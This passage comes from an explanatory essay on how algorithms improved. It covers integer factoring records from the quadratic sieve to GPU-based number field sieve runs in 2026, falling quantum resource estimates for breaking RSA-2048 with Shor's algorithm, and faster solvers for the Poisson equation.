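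The choice of bound is a compromise. A higher bound makes smooth results more common, but the solver then needs more of them and faces a larger system of equations. By a rule of thumb, a number with u times as many digits as the bound is smooth with a chance of about one in u^u. In the quadratic sieve, the results have about half as many digits as N, the number to be factored. For a bound B, u is therefore ln N / (2 ln B), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the total work is roughly B × u^u. The work is smallest when the two parts contribute about equally, which gives:

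work of the quadratic sieve ≈ exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

In 1994, a team that coordinated over the internet factored RSA-129. For this number, the bound allowed about half a million primes, and some 600 volunteers searched for smooth results for eight months.

### The number field sieve

The quadratic sieve is limited by the size of the numbers it produces, which have at least half as many digits as N. In 1988 John Pollard proposed a way to work with smaller numbers, and others extended his idea to numbers of any form. The resulting method, the number field sieve, has several stages.

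The first stage is polynomial selection. Since 3589 = 15³ + 14 × 15 + 4, the polynomial x³ + 14x + 4 equals 3589 at x = 15. Any N has many such polynomials, and the program searches for one that will produce small numbers later.

Sieving comes next. The program looks for pairs of whole numbers, a and b, for which two numbers are smooth at once:

- a − 15b
- a³ + 14ab² + 4b³

For a = 2 and b = 1, these are −13 and 40, both smooth with a bound of 13. The first number comes from ordinary remainder arithmetic. The second comes from a number field, a larger number system that contains a solution r of x³ + 14x + 4 = 0, and describes how a − br factors there. Replacing r with 15 turns an equation in the number field into a true statement about remainders on division by 3589, because the polynomial equals 3589 at 15. A set of pairs for which the products on both sides are squares therefore gives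 two squares with the same remainder, just as before.

The remaining stages assemble these squares. Filtering discards duplicate pairs and pairs that can't be part of a combination, linear algebra finds the combinations, and a final step calculates the square roots and the common divisor. Because number fields don't always have unique prime factorization, the program needs extra checks that the quadratic sieve doesn't.

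The gain comes from working with two smaller numbers instead of a single large one. With a 12-digit bound, the rule of thumb gives a 120-digit number a chance of one in ten billion of being smooth. Two 60-digit numbers are both smooth with a chance of about one in ten million, which is a thousand times better. As N grows, the number field sieve can also raise the degree of the polynomial, which keeps both numbers comparatively short. Its work grows as follows, where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9:

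work of the number field sieve ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Sieving still takes most of the computing time. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 with this method on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he used 643 GPU-days (one GPU running for one day) on polynomial selection, 3,813 on sieving and 467 on linear algebra. The sieving found 13.85 billion pairs, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. The system of equations had about 656 million rows.

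### Two formulas that cross

The two formulas give the following values for numbers of 100 and 250 digits:

| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^15 | quadratic sieve, by about 3 times |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^23 | number field sieve, by about 270 times |

These values are not counts of actual steps, because both formulas drop lower-order terms, which matter less as numbers grow but may be large at these sizes. The formulas are better at showing how the work for one method rises. For example, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a quadratic sieve for GPUs, factors RSA-100 in 51 seconds on an NVIDIA H100. RSA-155 took 700 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, about 49,000 times as long, while the quadratic sieve formula predicts about 33,000 times.

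By the bare formulas, the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve take equally long at about 124 digits. The record passed that size in 1994 with the quadratic sieve, and the number field sieve set its first general record in 1996. The new method therefore replaced the old one roughly at the size where they take equally long, and switching at that size saves no time. From then on, the work grew more slowly as the numbers got longer. In the record series this would appear as a bend rather than a step, with each increase in computing power adding more digits than before.

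The actual gain was somewhat larger than the formulas suggest. RSA-130, factored in 1996, raised the record by only one digit but took about a fifth of the computing time of RSA-129. Around this size, the number field sieve's work grows about fourfold for every ten digits added, so a fivefold saving equals about 12 digits, or about two years of progress at Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year.

If the number field sieve had been discovered later, when people were already factoring 250-digit numbers with the quadratic sieve, it would have let them factor numbers of about 310 digits with the same work. The extra 60 digits equal 11 years of progress at 5.5 digits a year, which is a large jump by any definition used so far.

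Something like this did happen for numbers of special form, such as a power of two plus or minus one, for which the number field sieve can use an unusually good polynomial. In 1990 it split the remaining 148-digit part of the ninth Fermat number, 2^512 + 1. That part was more than 30 digits longer than the largest general number anyone had factored by then. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists special numbers separately, and the 320-digit number 2^1061 − 1 became the largest on that list in 2012.

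Growth rates can also improve with no practical effect. The formula for the number field sieve's running time rests on unproved assumptions about smooth numbers. The best proven guarantee for any method, by Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance in 1992, has the same growth rate as the quadratic sieve. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that a Google AI system has produced a proof, which other mathematicians have yet to check, that would lower the exponent in that guarantee from 1/2 to 1/3.

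Factoring would then have made its first large step in 34 years, measured by proven growth rate as in Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms. But the constant in the new formula is 105, according to Exame, compared with 1.923 for the number field sieve. Ignoring lower-order terms, the new guarantee is better than the old one only for numbers with more than ten trillion digits.

### Fifty years of records

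The table lists some of the main records for general numbers. Until about 2000, teams reported their computing time in MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a machine that performs a million instructions per second. Later teams used core-years, and the amount of computation in a core-year depends on the processor. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Year | Digits | Method | Computing time | Processor |
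|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 39 | continued fractions | – | IBM 360/91 |
| 1984 | 71 | quadratic sieve | 0.1 MIPS-years | Cray |
| 1988 | 100 | quadratic sieve | – | many workstations |
| 1993 | 120 | quadratic sieve | 830 MIPS-years | mixed |
| 1994 | 129 | quadratic sieve | 5,000 MIPS-years | mixed |
| 1996 | 130 | number field sieve | 1,000 MIPS-years | mixed |
| February 1999 | 140 | number field sieve | 2,000 MIPS-years | mixed |
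| August 1999 | 155 | number field sieve | 8,000 MIPS-years | mixed |
| 2003 | 174 | number field sieve | – | mixed |
| 2005 | 200 | number field sieve | about 75 core-years | 2.2 GHz Opteron |
| 2009 | 232 | number field sieve | about 2,000 core-years | 2.2 GHz Opteron |
| 2019 | 240 | number field sieve | about 1,000 core-years | 2.1 GHz Xeon Gold 6130 |
| 2020 | 250 | number field sieve | about 2,700 core-years | 2.1 GHz Xeon Gold 6130 |
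| September 2026 | 260 | number field sieve | about 13 GPU-years | GPUs |
| September 2026 | 270 | – | – | up to 2,048 GPUs |

The spacing of the challenge numbers affects how far the record jumps. It went from 130 digits to 140 because the list had no 135-digit number. In 1999 it rose from 140 digits in February to 155 in August, and Cavallar (2000) reports that much of the team that factored RSA-140 also factored RSA-155. RSA-155 has 512 bits, the length of many keys that then protected electronic commerce, so factoring it mattered more than factoring a 145-digit number would have. The 15 extra digits equal less than three years of progress at 5.5 digits a year.

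The table supports Grace's estimate of a ten-thousandfold rise in computing time. If a 2.2 GHz core performs about two instructions per clock tick, the 2,000 core-years used for the 2009 factorization equal nearly 9 million MIPS-years, about 10,600 times the 830 MIPS-years used in 1993.

The two formulas also give a rough estimate of how much better methods contributed. Going from 120 to 232 digits with the quadratic sieve would have required about 100 million times as much work. The teams needed only about ten thousand times as much, so better methods and programs cut the work by a factor of roughly ten thousand. On a logarithmic scale, extra computing and better algorithms contributed about equally between 1993 and 2009. The extra computing came partly from faster processors and partly from using more of them for longer, so better algorithms contributed at least as much as faster processors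 alone. The formulas omit lower-order terms, and either factor could easily be off by several times.

### The 240-digit experiment

In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) describe the 2019 record, which involved two computations of the same size using the same software and hardware. One factored RSA-240. The other solved a discrete logarithm, that is, it found which power of a given number leaves a given remainder on division by a large prime. Other encryption systems rely on this problem, and a version of the number field sieve solves it. The factoring took about 1,000 core-years and the logarithm about 3,200. Boudot and colleagues conclude that the logarithm is not much harder.

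The computing time was also well below what earlier records had suggested. By the formula, RSA-240 should need 2.25 times as much work as RSA-768, the 232-digit record of 2009. RSA-768 took about 2,000 core-years, so the same program on the same processors would have needed about 4,500 core-years for RSA-240. It took 1,000, a 4.5-fold reduction from better software and faster cores together.

To separate the gains from software and hardware, the team needed a comparison on fixed hardware. The logarithm suited this better because its previous record, set in 2016, used a more similar processor. After allowing for hardware, the team estimated that better algorithms and software had made the logarithm computation about three times faster than earlier records implied. If factoring gained as much from algorithms and software, newer cores made it only about 1.5 times faster over ten years.

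That figure understates hardware progress. Each Xeon processor contains 16 cores, and a core-year counts only one, so a team that could afford the same number of processors as in 2009 had far more cores. Core-years measure how well a program uses each core but leave out how many cores a team can afford, which the digit record also depends on.

The software gain came entirely from improvements to existing methods. Before the main run, the team simulated the sieving and filtering with different settings to choose a better balance between the number of pairs and the size of the system of equations. For part of the search, they sieved only one of the two numbers in each pair and tested the other with a technique that checks a large batch of numbers for smoothness at once. Such improvements accumulated over ten years and appeared together because nobody set a record in the meantime.

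The record still rose by only eight digits in ten years, while the computing time used fell by half. A team willing to use as much computing time as the RSA-768 team could have factored a larger number, or factored RSA-240 earlier. The digit record therefore depends heavily on effort, which dropped after the company stopped paying prizes in 2007.

The same group factored RSA-250 a few months later, in February 2020. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) describes a computation on tens of thousands of machines around the world. *RSA-250 Factored* divides the 2,700 core-years into 2,450 for sieving and 250 for solving the system of equations. The total is 2.7 times that of RSA-240, which was factored with nearly the same program and processor. The formula predicts almost exactly this increase for a number ten digits longer.

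### Two records in one month

After RSA-250, the record did not change for six and a half years, until Lu found the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. His later account describes using the number field sieve. Before he gave any details, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he might have tested primes at random, but there are far too many 130-digit primes for that to be practical. The article also quotes Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, who expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250.

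With three times as much computation, the factoring would take about 8,000 core-years on 2020 processors. Lu used 4,900 GPU-days, or about 13 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 cores. He estimated that the computing cost $414,000, and the main computation took about two weeks.

It is hard to say how much of this is algorithmic progress. Lu started from CADO-NFS, the program behind RSA-240 and RSA-250, and moved its heaviest parts, the sieving and the linear algebra, to GPUs. AI coding agents helped to write and tune the code. Researchers had moved some of the work to GPUs before. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, for example, describes using a GPU for one part of the sieving stage and leaving the memory-intensive rest to ordinary processors. Lu reports that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known techniques, and Root.cz stresses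 that the mathematics is unchanged. As with the GPU solvers for linear programs, the tenfold saving isn't purely algorithmic because the chip changed too.

The second record followed within weeks. Steve Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with help from the company's model Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* also mentions the result. Both reports are brief and second-hand, and neither gives the total computing time. By the formula, RSA-896 requires about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260.

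Whether these records amount to a jump depends on the baseline. From 2009 to 2020 the record grew by only about 1.8 digits a year. At that rate, 20 digits would take 11 years. They took six and a half, which put the record about four and a half years ahead of that trend. At Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year, 20 digits would take less than four years, and the record is still far behind that trend.

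### Forecasts that failed

In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to readers of *Scientific American* with a message encrypted using the number later called RSA-129. He printed Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. Seventeen years later, volunteers factored RSA-129.

Faster computers explain almost none of this error. The factoring took 5,000 MIPS-years, and one MIPS was defined by the speed of the VAX-11/780, a computer released in 1977. A single VAX running the 1994 program would have needed about 5,000 years, one eight-trillionth of the estimate.

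The better method had a precursor by early 1978, when the inventors of RSA published a table of factoring times based on an algorithm by Richard Schroeppel. The work it requires follows the same growth formula as the quadratic sieve's. At a million operations a second, this formula gives about 20,000 years for RSA-129. The estimate of 40 quadrillion years therefore seems to come from an older method, which RSA's inventors replaced within months. The remaining gap between 20,000 years and eight months is mostly due to the number of computers used.

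Richard Brent took the opposite approach in about 2000. He did not estimate the cost of a method but extended the record series. The work of the number field sieve depends mainly on the cube root of the number of digits, so if computing power grows exponentially, the cube root of the record should rise along a nearly straight line. Brent fitted such a line to the past records:

year = 13.24 × (cube root of the number of digits) + 1928.6

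His forecast was very accurate for nine years. The formula gives the end of 2009 for 232 digits, and the RSA-768 team finished on 12 December 2009. Its later dates were too early, by eight years for 250 digits (2012) and by more than twelve years for 270 digits (2014). It gives 2018 for 309 digits, the length of a 1,024-bit key, but no one has publicly factored a general number of that size.

Staying on the line would have taken more than steady progress in hardware. Going from 155 digits in 1999 to 309 in 2018 means about 7.6 million times more work with the number field sieve, so the computing effort would have had to double about every ten months. Machines that double in speed every two years become only about 600 times faster in that time. The remaining factor of more than 12,000 would have had to come from better programs and from using ever more machines. Before 2000 the internet had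 made it easy to recruit thousands of idle computers, but the number of machines could not keep growing at the same rate.

Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year fails as a forecast for similar reasons, although she didn't offer it as one. At that rate, the record would have reached about 288 digits by early 2020 and 324 by September 2026.

Estimates for factoring 1,024-bit keys are now based on measurements. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) gives 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. Multiplying the core-years used for RSA-250 by the ratio from the formula gives about 550,000. Applying the same ratio to Lu's costs gives about $33 million at his prices, which a government or a large company could afford. This scaling assumes that the system of equations remains manageable, which may not be true at this size.

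The estimates also assume that an attacker has to factor the key. Xakep describes researchers who forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it, using a 2007 variant of the number field sieve and about 1,380 core-years. The attack works only if the target temporarily applies its private key to unprotected data that the attacker submits, which most common systems do not do. Factoring records don't include such attacks, even though this one reduces the computation needed for a forgery several hundredfold.

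Forecasts based on known methods could still be wrong in the same way as the 1977 estimate. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the paper Anthropic then published does not concern RSA, and the rumours remain unconfirmed. Cook estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key, the minimum length now recommended, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. The only known method that would make this practical, Shor's algorithm, requires a large quantum computer.

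## Factoring on a quantum computer: how the estimated cost fell

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, could factor a 2,048-bit number on a large and reliable enough quantum computer. Nobody has built such a machine, but researchers have estimated for more than a decade how large it would have to be. Their estimates change only when the method improves or they assume a different machine, so any difference between two estimates that assume the same machine is algorithmic progress. However, nobody has tested these estimates by running the algorithm at this size.

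### Finding a period

Suppose we want to factor 91. We multiply 3 by itself repeatedly and keep only the remainder on division by 91. The remainders are 3, 9, 27, 81, 61 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 6. Half the period is 3, and the third remainder is 27. 91 divides 27² − 1², which equals 26 × 28. This is the same kind of difference of two squares used in the sieves. Euclid's method gives 13 as the largest common divisor of 26 and 91, and 7 as that of 28 and 91. If the period is odd, or if the remainder at half the period is 90, we start again with another number. Each attempt has at least a 50% chance of working.

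For a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 decimal digits, the period is usually hundreds of digits long, so an ordinary computer can't step through the powers until they repeat. A quantum computer's qubits can each be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a row of them can hold a combination of all the exponents at once. The machine calculates the remainders for the whole combination in one pass. Measuring the result gives a single remainder, say 27, and leaves only the exponents that produce it, in this case 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform turns this even spacing into a number that an ordinary computer can use to find the period.

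Calculating the powers takes nearly all the computing resources. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) note in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that an ordinary computer can raise a 2048-bit number to a power in under a second. A quantum computer would be many orders of magnitude slower because it has to correct its hardware's errors.

### Why one reliable qubit takes more than a thousand

Most estimates assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, while the computation needs billions of operations. The usual remedy is the surface code, which spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over a square patch of physical qubits. The machine compares neighbouring qubits about once every microsecond, which exposes errors without revealing the stored data. At that error rate, making a patch two qubits wider reduces its errors about tenfold. Gidney and Ekerå needed patches 27 qubits wide. Each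 patch takes up 2 × 28², or 1,568, physical qubits, including those used for checking and spacing.

The Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, is the basic step of the arithmetic. The surface code can't perform it directly, so each gate uses up a "magic state" made in a part of the machine called a factory. More factories make the machine faster but also larger. Austin Fowler and colleagues described this trade-off in *Surface codes* (2012). Multiplying the number of qubits by the number of days gives a single measure of size and time, in qubit-days.

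### The estimates since 2012

Gidney and Ekerå collected earlier estimates, including those of Fowler's group and of Gheorghiu and Mosca, and listed the assumptions behind each. Two later estimates come from Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) and *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) by Webster, Berent and colleagues. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) has the lowest figure in the table, for an unusual type of qubit.

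| Date | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed error rate | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fowler and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| early 2019 | Gheorghiu and Mosca | 170 million | 1 day | 0.1% | 170 |
| May 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| May 2025 | Gidney | under 1 million | 5 days | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| February 2026 | Webster and colleagues | under 100,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | about 3 |
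| October 2026 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days | almost no bit flips | 0.07 |

Only the 2012, May 2019 and 2025 estimates assume nearly the same machine, a flat grid in which each qubit interacts with its neighbours and a round of error checks takes one microsecond. Even among these, Gidney and Ekerå assumed a slower control system than Fowler's group did. Gheorghiu and Mosca assumed rounds five times as fast, which makes their total five times smaller by Gidney and Ekerå's rule of thumb. With one-microsecond rounds, that total would be about 850 million qubit-days, not much below the 2012 figure.

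### What changed in 2019

Gidney and Ekerå started from a plain version of Shor's algorithm and added improvements one at a time, so we can see what each contributed. For a 2,048-bit number, their formulas give:

| Improvement | Toffoli gates afterwards | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 340 billion | |
| Shorter exponents (Ekerå and Håstad, 2017) | 260 billion | 1.3 |
| Cheaper handling of remainders (Zalka, 2006) | 100 billion | 2.5 |
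| Table lookups | 2.7 billion | nearly 40 |

The largest saving came from table lookups. The plain version takes the exponent one bit at a time and multiplies once for each. The 2019 version takes five bits at a time and looks up the answer for that group in a table that an ordinary computer prepared. It does the same within each multiplication, so 25 small steps become one. Larger groups would merge more steps, but the table doubles with every extra bit.

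The idea of working in groups dates from 2005 and 2006, and Gidney worked out this use of it in 2019. The paper mostly combines published techniques, several of them by Gidney or Ekerå. The plain version is also a weak baseline, because Zalka had already described a design with about 100 billion gates in 1998. The paper's design uses about 37 times fewer gates than Zalka's.

Fewer gates require fewer magic states. Fowler's design needed about 1,200 magic state factories to finish in a day, while Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design needed 28 to finish in eight hours. This is how reducing the arithmetic cut the number of qubits 50-fold. Fowler's machine could also run the same gates faster than the 2019 machine, because its control system reacted in 0.1 microseconds instead of 10.

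### What changed in 2025

Gidney kept the 2019 assumptions and cut the number of qubits about 22-fold, to 897,864, which he rounded up to a million. His figures allow a rough division of the saving:

| Part of the machine | 2019 | 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits holding data | 6,200 | about 1,400 | 4.4 |
| Physical qubits for each of them | 1,568 | about 520 on average | 3 |
| Factories, workspace and routing | about 10 million | 170,000 | about 60 |

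The saving in logical qubits comes mainly from a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published in 2024. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic with an n-bit number needs at least n qubits. The new method works with remainders on division by many small primes. Any whole number below 105, for example, is determined by its remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7. The quantum computer handles one 21-bit prime at a time and adds its contribution to a running total, keeping only the leading 33 bits of that total.

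The method originally used 2 trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion. He also used a 2017 technique by Ekerå and Håstad that splits the work into about nine shorter runs, each needing fewer qubits.

The threefold saving in storage comes from yoked surface codes, which Gidney and three colleagues proposed in 2023. These codes pack idle qubits more densely by checking groups of patches together. Magic state cultivation, which Gidney and two others published in 2024, shrank each factory to about a tenth of its former size, and the new design uses 6 factories instead of 28.

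These ideas existed before anyone combined them, but the delay was much shorter than the decades that passed before solvers made good use of cutting planes. Gidney and Ekerå had already listed smaller factories and denser storage as future work in 2019.

The 2025 design needs fewer qubits than the 2019 one, but it uses 2.4 times as many Toffoli gates and takes about 16 times as long, so the number of qubit-days fell only from 5.9 million to 4.5 million. This comparison understates the improvement, because the 2019 design could not run on a much smaller machine even if given more time. With a single factory, it needed 16 million qubits and six days. The 2025 design needs about one-eighteenth as many qubits for a similar running time.

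### The estimates of 2026

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. The much lower estimates of 2026 assume different hardware. Webster and colleagues at Iceberg Quantum store many logical qubits together in one block instead of giving each its own patch. Their algorithm is based on Gidney's, so most of the saving comes from the error correction.

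Such codes were known earlier, but *The Physics of Quantum Information* said in 2022 that they seemed to need much lower error rates than the surface code. Webster and colleagues assume the usual error rate of 0.1 percent, but their blocks require connections between qubits that aren't neighbours. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that each qubit would need ten connections, that nobody has simulated the codes extensively, and that the codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors occurred. They leave the design out of their chart, which covers only comparable machines. A later variant, *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026), needs only eight connections per qubit and uses 120,820 qubits.

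Hardware speed matters as much as layout. If a round of checks takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, as it might in a machine built from single atoms, the original Pinnacle design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month.

The October estimate comes from a team led by the French company Alice & Bob, which builds "cat qubits". These rarely flip between 0 and 1 (a bit flip), so most of the error correction can focus on the other kind of error, the phase flip. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the team assumes that each qubit goes 100 years without a bit flip, while the company has achieved about 44 minutes. With a bit flip every hour, the number of qubits needed doubles to about 45,000. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) notes that the study is not peer-reviewed and that the company has an interest in the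 result.

Work on the algorithm itself has also continued. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* described circuits, found by a search guided by language models, that use fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's 2025 estimate. But using fewer gates does not necessarily reduce the number of qubits. Gidney's 2025 estimate needed fewer qubits than the 2019 estimate by Gidney and Ekerå, but more gates.

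### A better growth rate that has not lowered the estimates

In *An Efficient Quantum Factoring Algorithm* (2023), Oded Regev described an algorithm whose operations per run grow more slowly with the length of the number being factored than those of Shor's algorithm. Shor's algorithm raises one number to very large powers. Regev's uses many small numbers and looks for a combination of their powers whose square leaves a remainder of 1, like 27 in the example of 91. The powers can be much smaller, so a run needs fewer multiplications of full-length numbers. *Unconditional correctness of recent quantum algorithms for factoring and computing discrete logarithms* (2024) describes Shor's algorithm as the special case with a single number.

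The number of operations in one run of Regev's algorithm grows roughly as n^1.5 for an n-bit number, instead of n² for Shor's. At 2,048 bits, n^1.5 is about 45 times smaller than n². But Regev's algorithm needs about √n + 4 runs, or 49 at this size, so the total work doesn't fall. Shorter runs are still useful because errors have less time to occur in each one.

The formulas also assume fast multiplication methods that help only when the numbers are long. Gidney and Ekerå roughly estimate that, in Shor's algorithm, these methods start to help somewhere above 2,048 bits. One of them would need about 6,000 extra logical qubits, which would take up as much space as fifty more factories.

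None of the estimates in the table uses Regev's algorithm, and Gidney chose Ekerå and Håstad's variant of Shor's algorithm in 2025. Later work has tried to make Regev's algorithm more practical. *Space-Optimized and Experimental Implementations of Regev's Quantum Factoring Algorithm* (2025) reduces the number of qubits it needs, and *Streaming Regev's Quantum Factoring Algorithm* (2026) presents another variant. It is not yet known whether Regev's algorithm will help at 2,048 bits. By Sherry and Thompson's measure, which counts only growth rates, Regev's paper would be an improvement, while the 2019 and 2025 papers would barely count.

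### Steps, and how far to trust them

The estimated number of qubits needed fell in steps. From 2012 to early 2019 it fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Gidney and Ekerå then cut it by a factor of 8.5 within months, equal to about eight years of progress at that rate. The 2025 cut, by a factor of 22, took six years but was equal to nearly twelve years at the same rate. If the cost is measured in qubit-days, only the 2019 step remains. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) fits a smooth exponential curve to such estimates, but a curve through so few points is weak evidence of the path between them.

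The steps also depend on when people publish. The three main ideas behind the 2025 estimate appeared separately in 2023 and 2024. If someone had recalculated the total after each one, the series would show several smaller drops. Researchers also have little reason to publish an estimate higher than the last, so errors that make an estimate too low are more likely to enter the series.

Gidney is an author of both large reductions on the standard grid, of several techniques behind them, and of the papers used to decide which earlier estimates are comparable. Webster and colleagues then built on his algorithm. These estimates therefore come mostly from a small, overlapping group rather than from independent attempts at the same problem, so they can't show how often jumps occur in general.

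A mistake in these estimates could go unnoticed until someone builds the machine, whereas a mistake in a SAT solver shows up as a wrong answer. Gidney and Ekerå call their figures ballpark estimates and warn of large uncertainties. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) uses proof-checking software to verify a version of the algorithm with their 2019 gate count, but the proof covers only the logical circuit, not the error correction that takes up most of the machine.

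Future estimates may be harder for outsiders to check. In 2026, Babbush, Gidney and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin, nearly 20 times fewer than previously estimated. They withheld the circuits to keep them from attackers, and instead published a cryptographic proof that circuits of the stated size exist. Others can verify the gate count but can't see which techniques produced the reduction.

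## The Poisson equation and spin models: faster methods for two standard physics problems

Physicists were among the first users of electronic computers and have been refining some of the same calculations ever since. One of these is solving the Poisson equation. According to *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), a report that more than 300 scientists prepared for the US Department of Energy, better algorithms made this calculation more than a million times faster over four decades, about as much as faster hardware did.

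### The Poisson equation on a grid

The Poisson equation gives the electric potential around a set of charges, or the gravitational potential around a set of masses. Many fluid-flow programs solve a similar equation for the pressure at every time step. McCurdy, Stechel and colleagues (2002) note in *Theory and Modeling in Nanoscience* that all methods for calculating the electronic structure of materials need to solve the Poisson equation.

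A program calculates the potential in a cube only at the points of a grid, with n points along each side. At each grid point, six times the potential minus the sum of the potentials at the six neighbours equals a known number that depends on the charge there. This gives n³ equations with n³ unknowns, or 262,144 of each for n = 64.

A line of three points is easier to follow. Suppose the potential is zero at both ends and there is a charge at the first point. Each point now has two neighbours instead of six, so the equations are:

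- 2a − b = 4
- −a + 2b − c = 0
- −b + 2c = 0

The solution is a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1.

### From elimination to multigrid

Gaussian elimination uses each equation to remove one unknown from the remaining equations. Here the first equation gives a = 2 + b/2, which turns the second into 1.5b − c = 2, and so on. A cube requires much more computation. If the program numbers the points layer by layer, a point's neighbour in the next layer comes n² places later. Removing one unknown can therefore change a block of n² by n² coefficients, and removing all n³ unknowns takes about n⁷ operations. This version is called banded elimination because all the nonzero coefficients stay within a band. The program also has to store about n⁵ numbers, most of which were zero at the start.

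Relaxation avoids this growth because it never combines equations. The program starts with a guess and sweeps through the grid, setting each point to the value that satisfies its equation. Starting from zero, the first sweep over the three points gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the second gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.75. Each further sweep halves the error. A sweep over a cube takes about n³ operations, but corrections spread slowly from neighbour to neighbour, so the number of sweeps grows as n². For n = 64, the standard formula gives about 985 sweeps for each additional correct digit.

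Successive over-relaxation, or SOR, speeds this up by moving each value further than its equation requires. David Young worked out the best distance to move in 1950. For n = 64, it is 1.91 times the ordinary correction, which reduces the number of sweeps from 985 to about 24. With SOR, the number of sweeps grows as n instead of n².

The best factor is hard to find for irregular problems, but the conjugate gradient method doesn't need one. It treats the solution as the lowest point of a valley. Each step moves to the lowest point along one direction, chosen so that no step undoes the progress of earlier ones. With three unknowns it needs at most three steps. On a large grid the valley is long and narrow, and the number of steps again grows as n. A preconditioner, a quickly computed approximate solution applied at every step, makes the valley rounder and can reduce the growth to the square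 root of n. In the report's second volume (2004), the U.S. Department of Energy notes that this combination was common in its simulation codes but "does not scale indefinitely".

Multigrid removes the remaining dependence on n. A few sweeps of relaxation remove the jagged part of the error, but the smooth part remains because neighbouring points already nearly agree. The program therefore solves for this smooth error on a grid with twice the spacing, where the error spans half as many points and relaxation removes it faster. It repeats this on ever coarser grids until only a few points remain, then carries the corrections back to the finest grid.

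Each coarser grid has an eighth as many points as the one before, so the coarser grids together add only about a seventh to the work on the finest grid. One cycle through the grids reduces the error by about the same factor however large n is. Full multigrid also solves the equation on the coarsest grid first and uses each grid's result as the starting guess for the next finer one, so a fixed number of cycles per grid is enough.

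The table follows lecture slides published by SINTEF (2008), a Norwegian research institute. The last two columns apply the formulas to n = 64, using base-2 logarithms.

| Year | Method | Reference | Storage | Operations | Operations for n = 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded elimination | von Neumann and Goldstine | n⁵ | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | |
| 1950 | SOR with the best factor | Young | n³ | n⁴ log n | 101 million | 43,700 times |
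| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | Reid | n³ | n³·⁵ log n | 12.6 million | 8 times |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | Brandt | n³ | n³ | 262,144 | 48 times |

### Twenty-four doublings

Going from n⁷ to n³ operations reduces the work by a factor of n⁴. For n = 64, this is about 16.8 million, or 24 doublings. In SINTEF's example, a calculation that took six months now takes a second.

McCurdy and colleagues put the growth of computing power on a single chip at one doubling every 18 months. At that rate, computing power would have doubled nearly 25 times in the 37 years from 1947 to 1984, about the same gain as from algorithms. With a doubling every two years, it would have doubled only 18.5 times, clearly less than the gain from algorithms. Either way, the hardware figure is partly an assumption, because there were no chips until the late 1950s.

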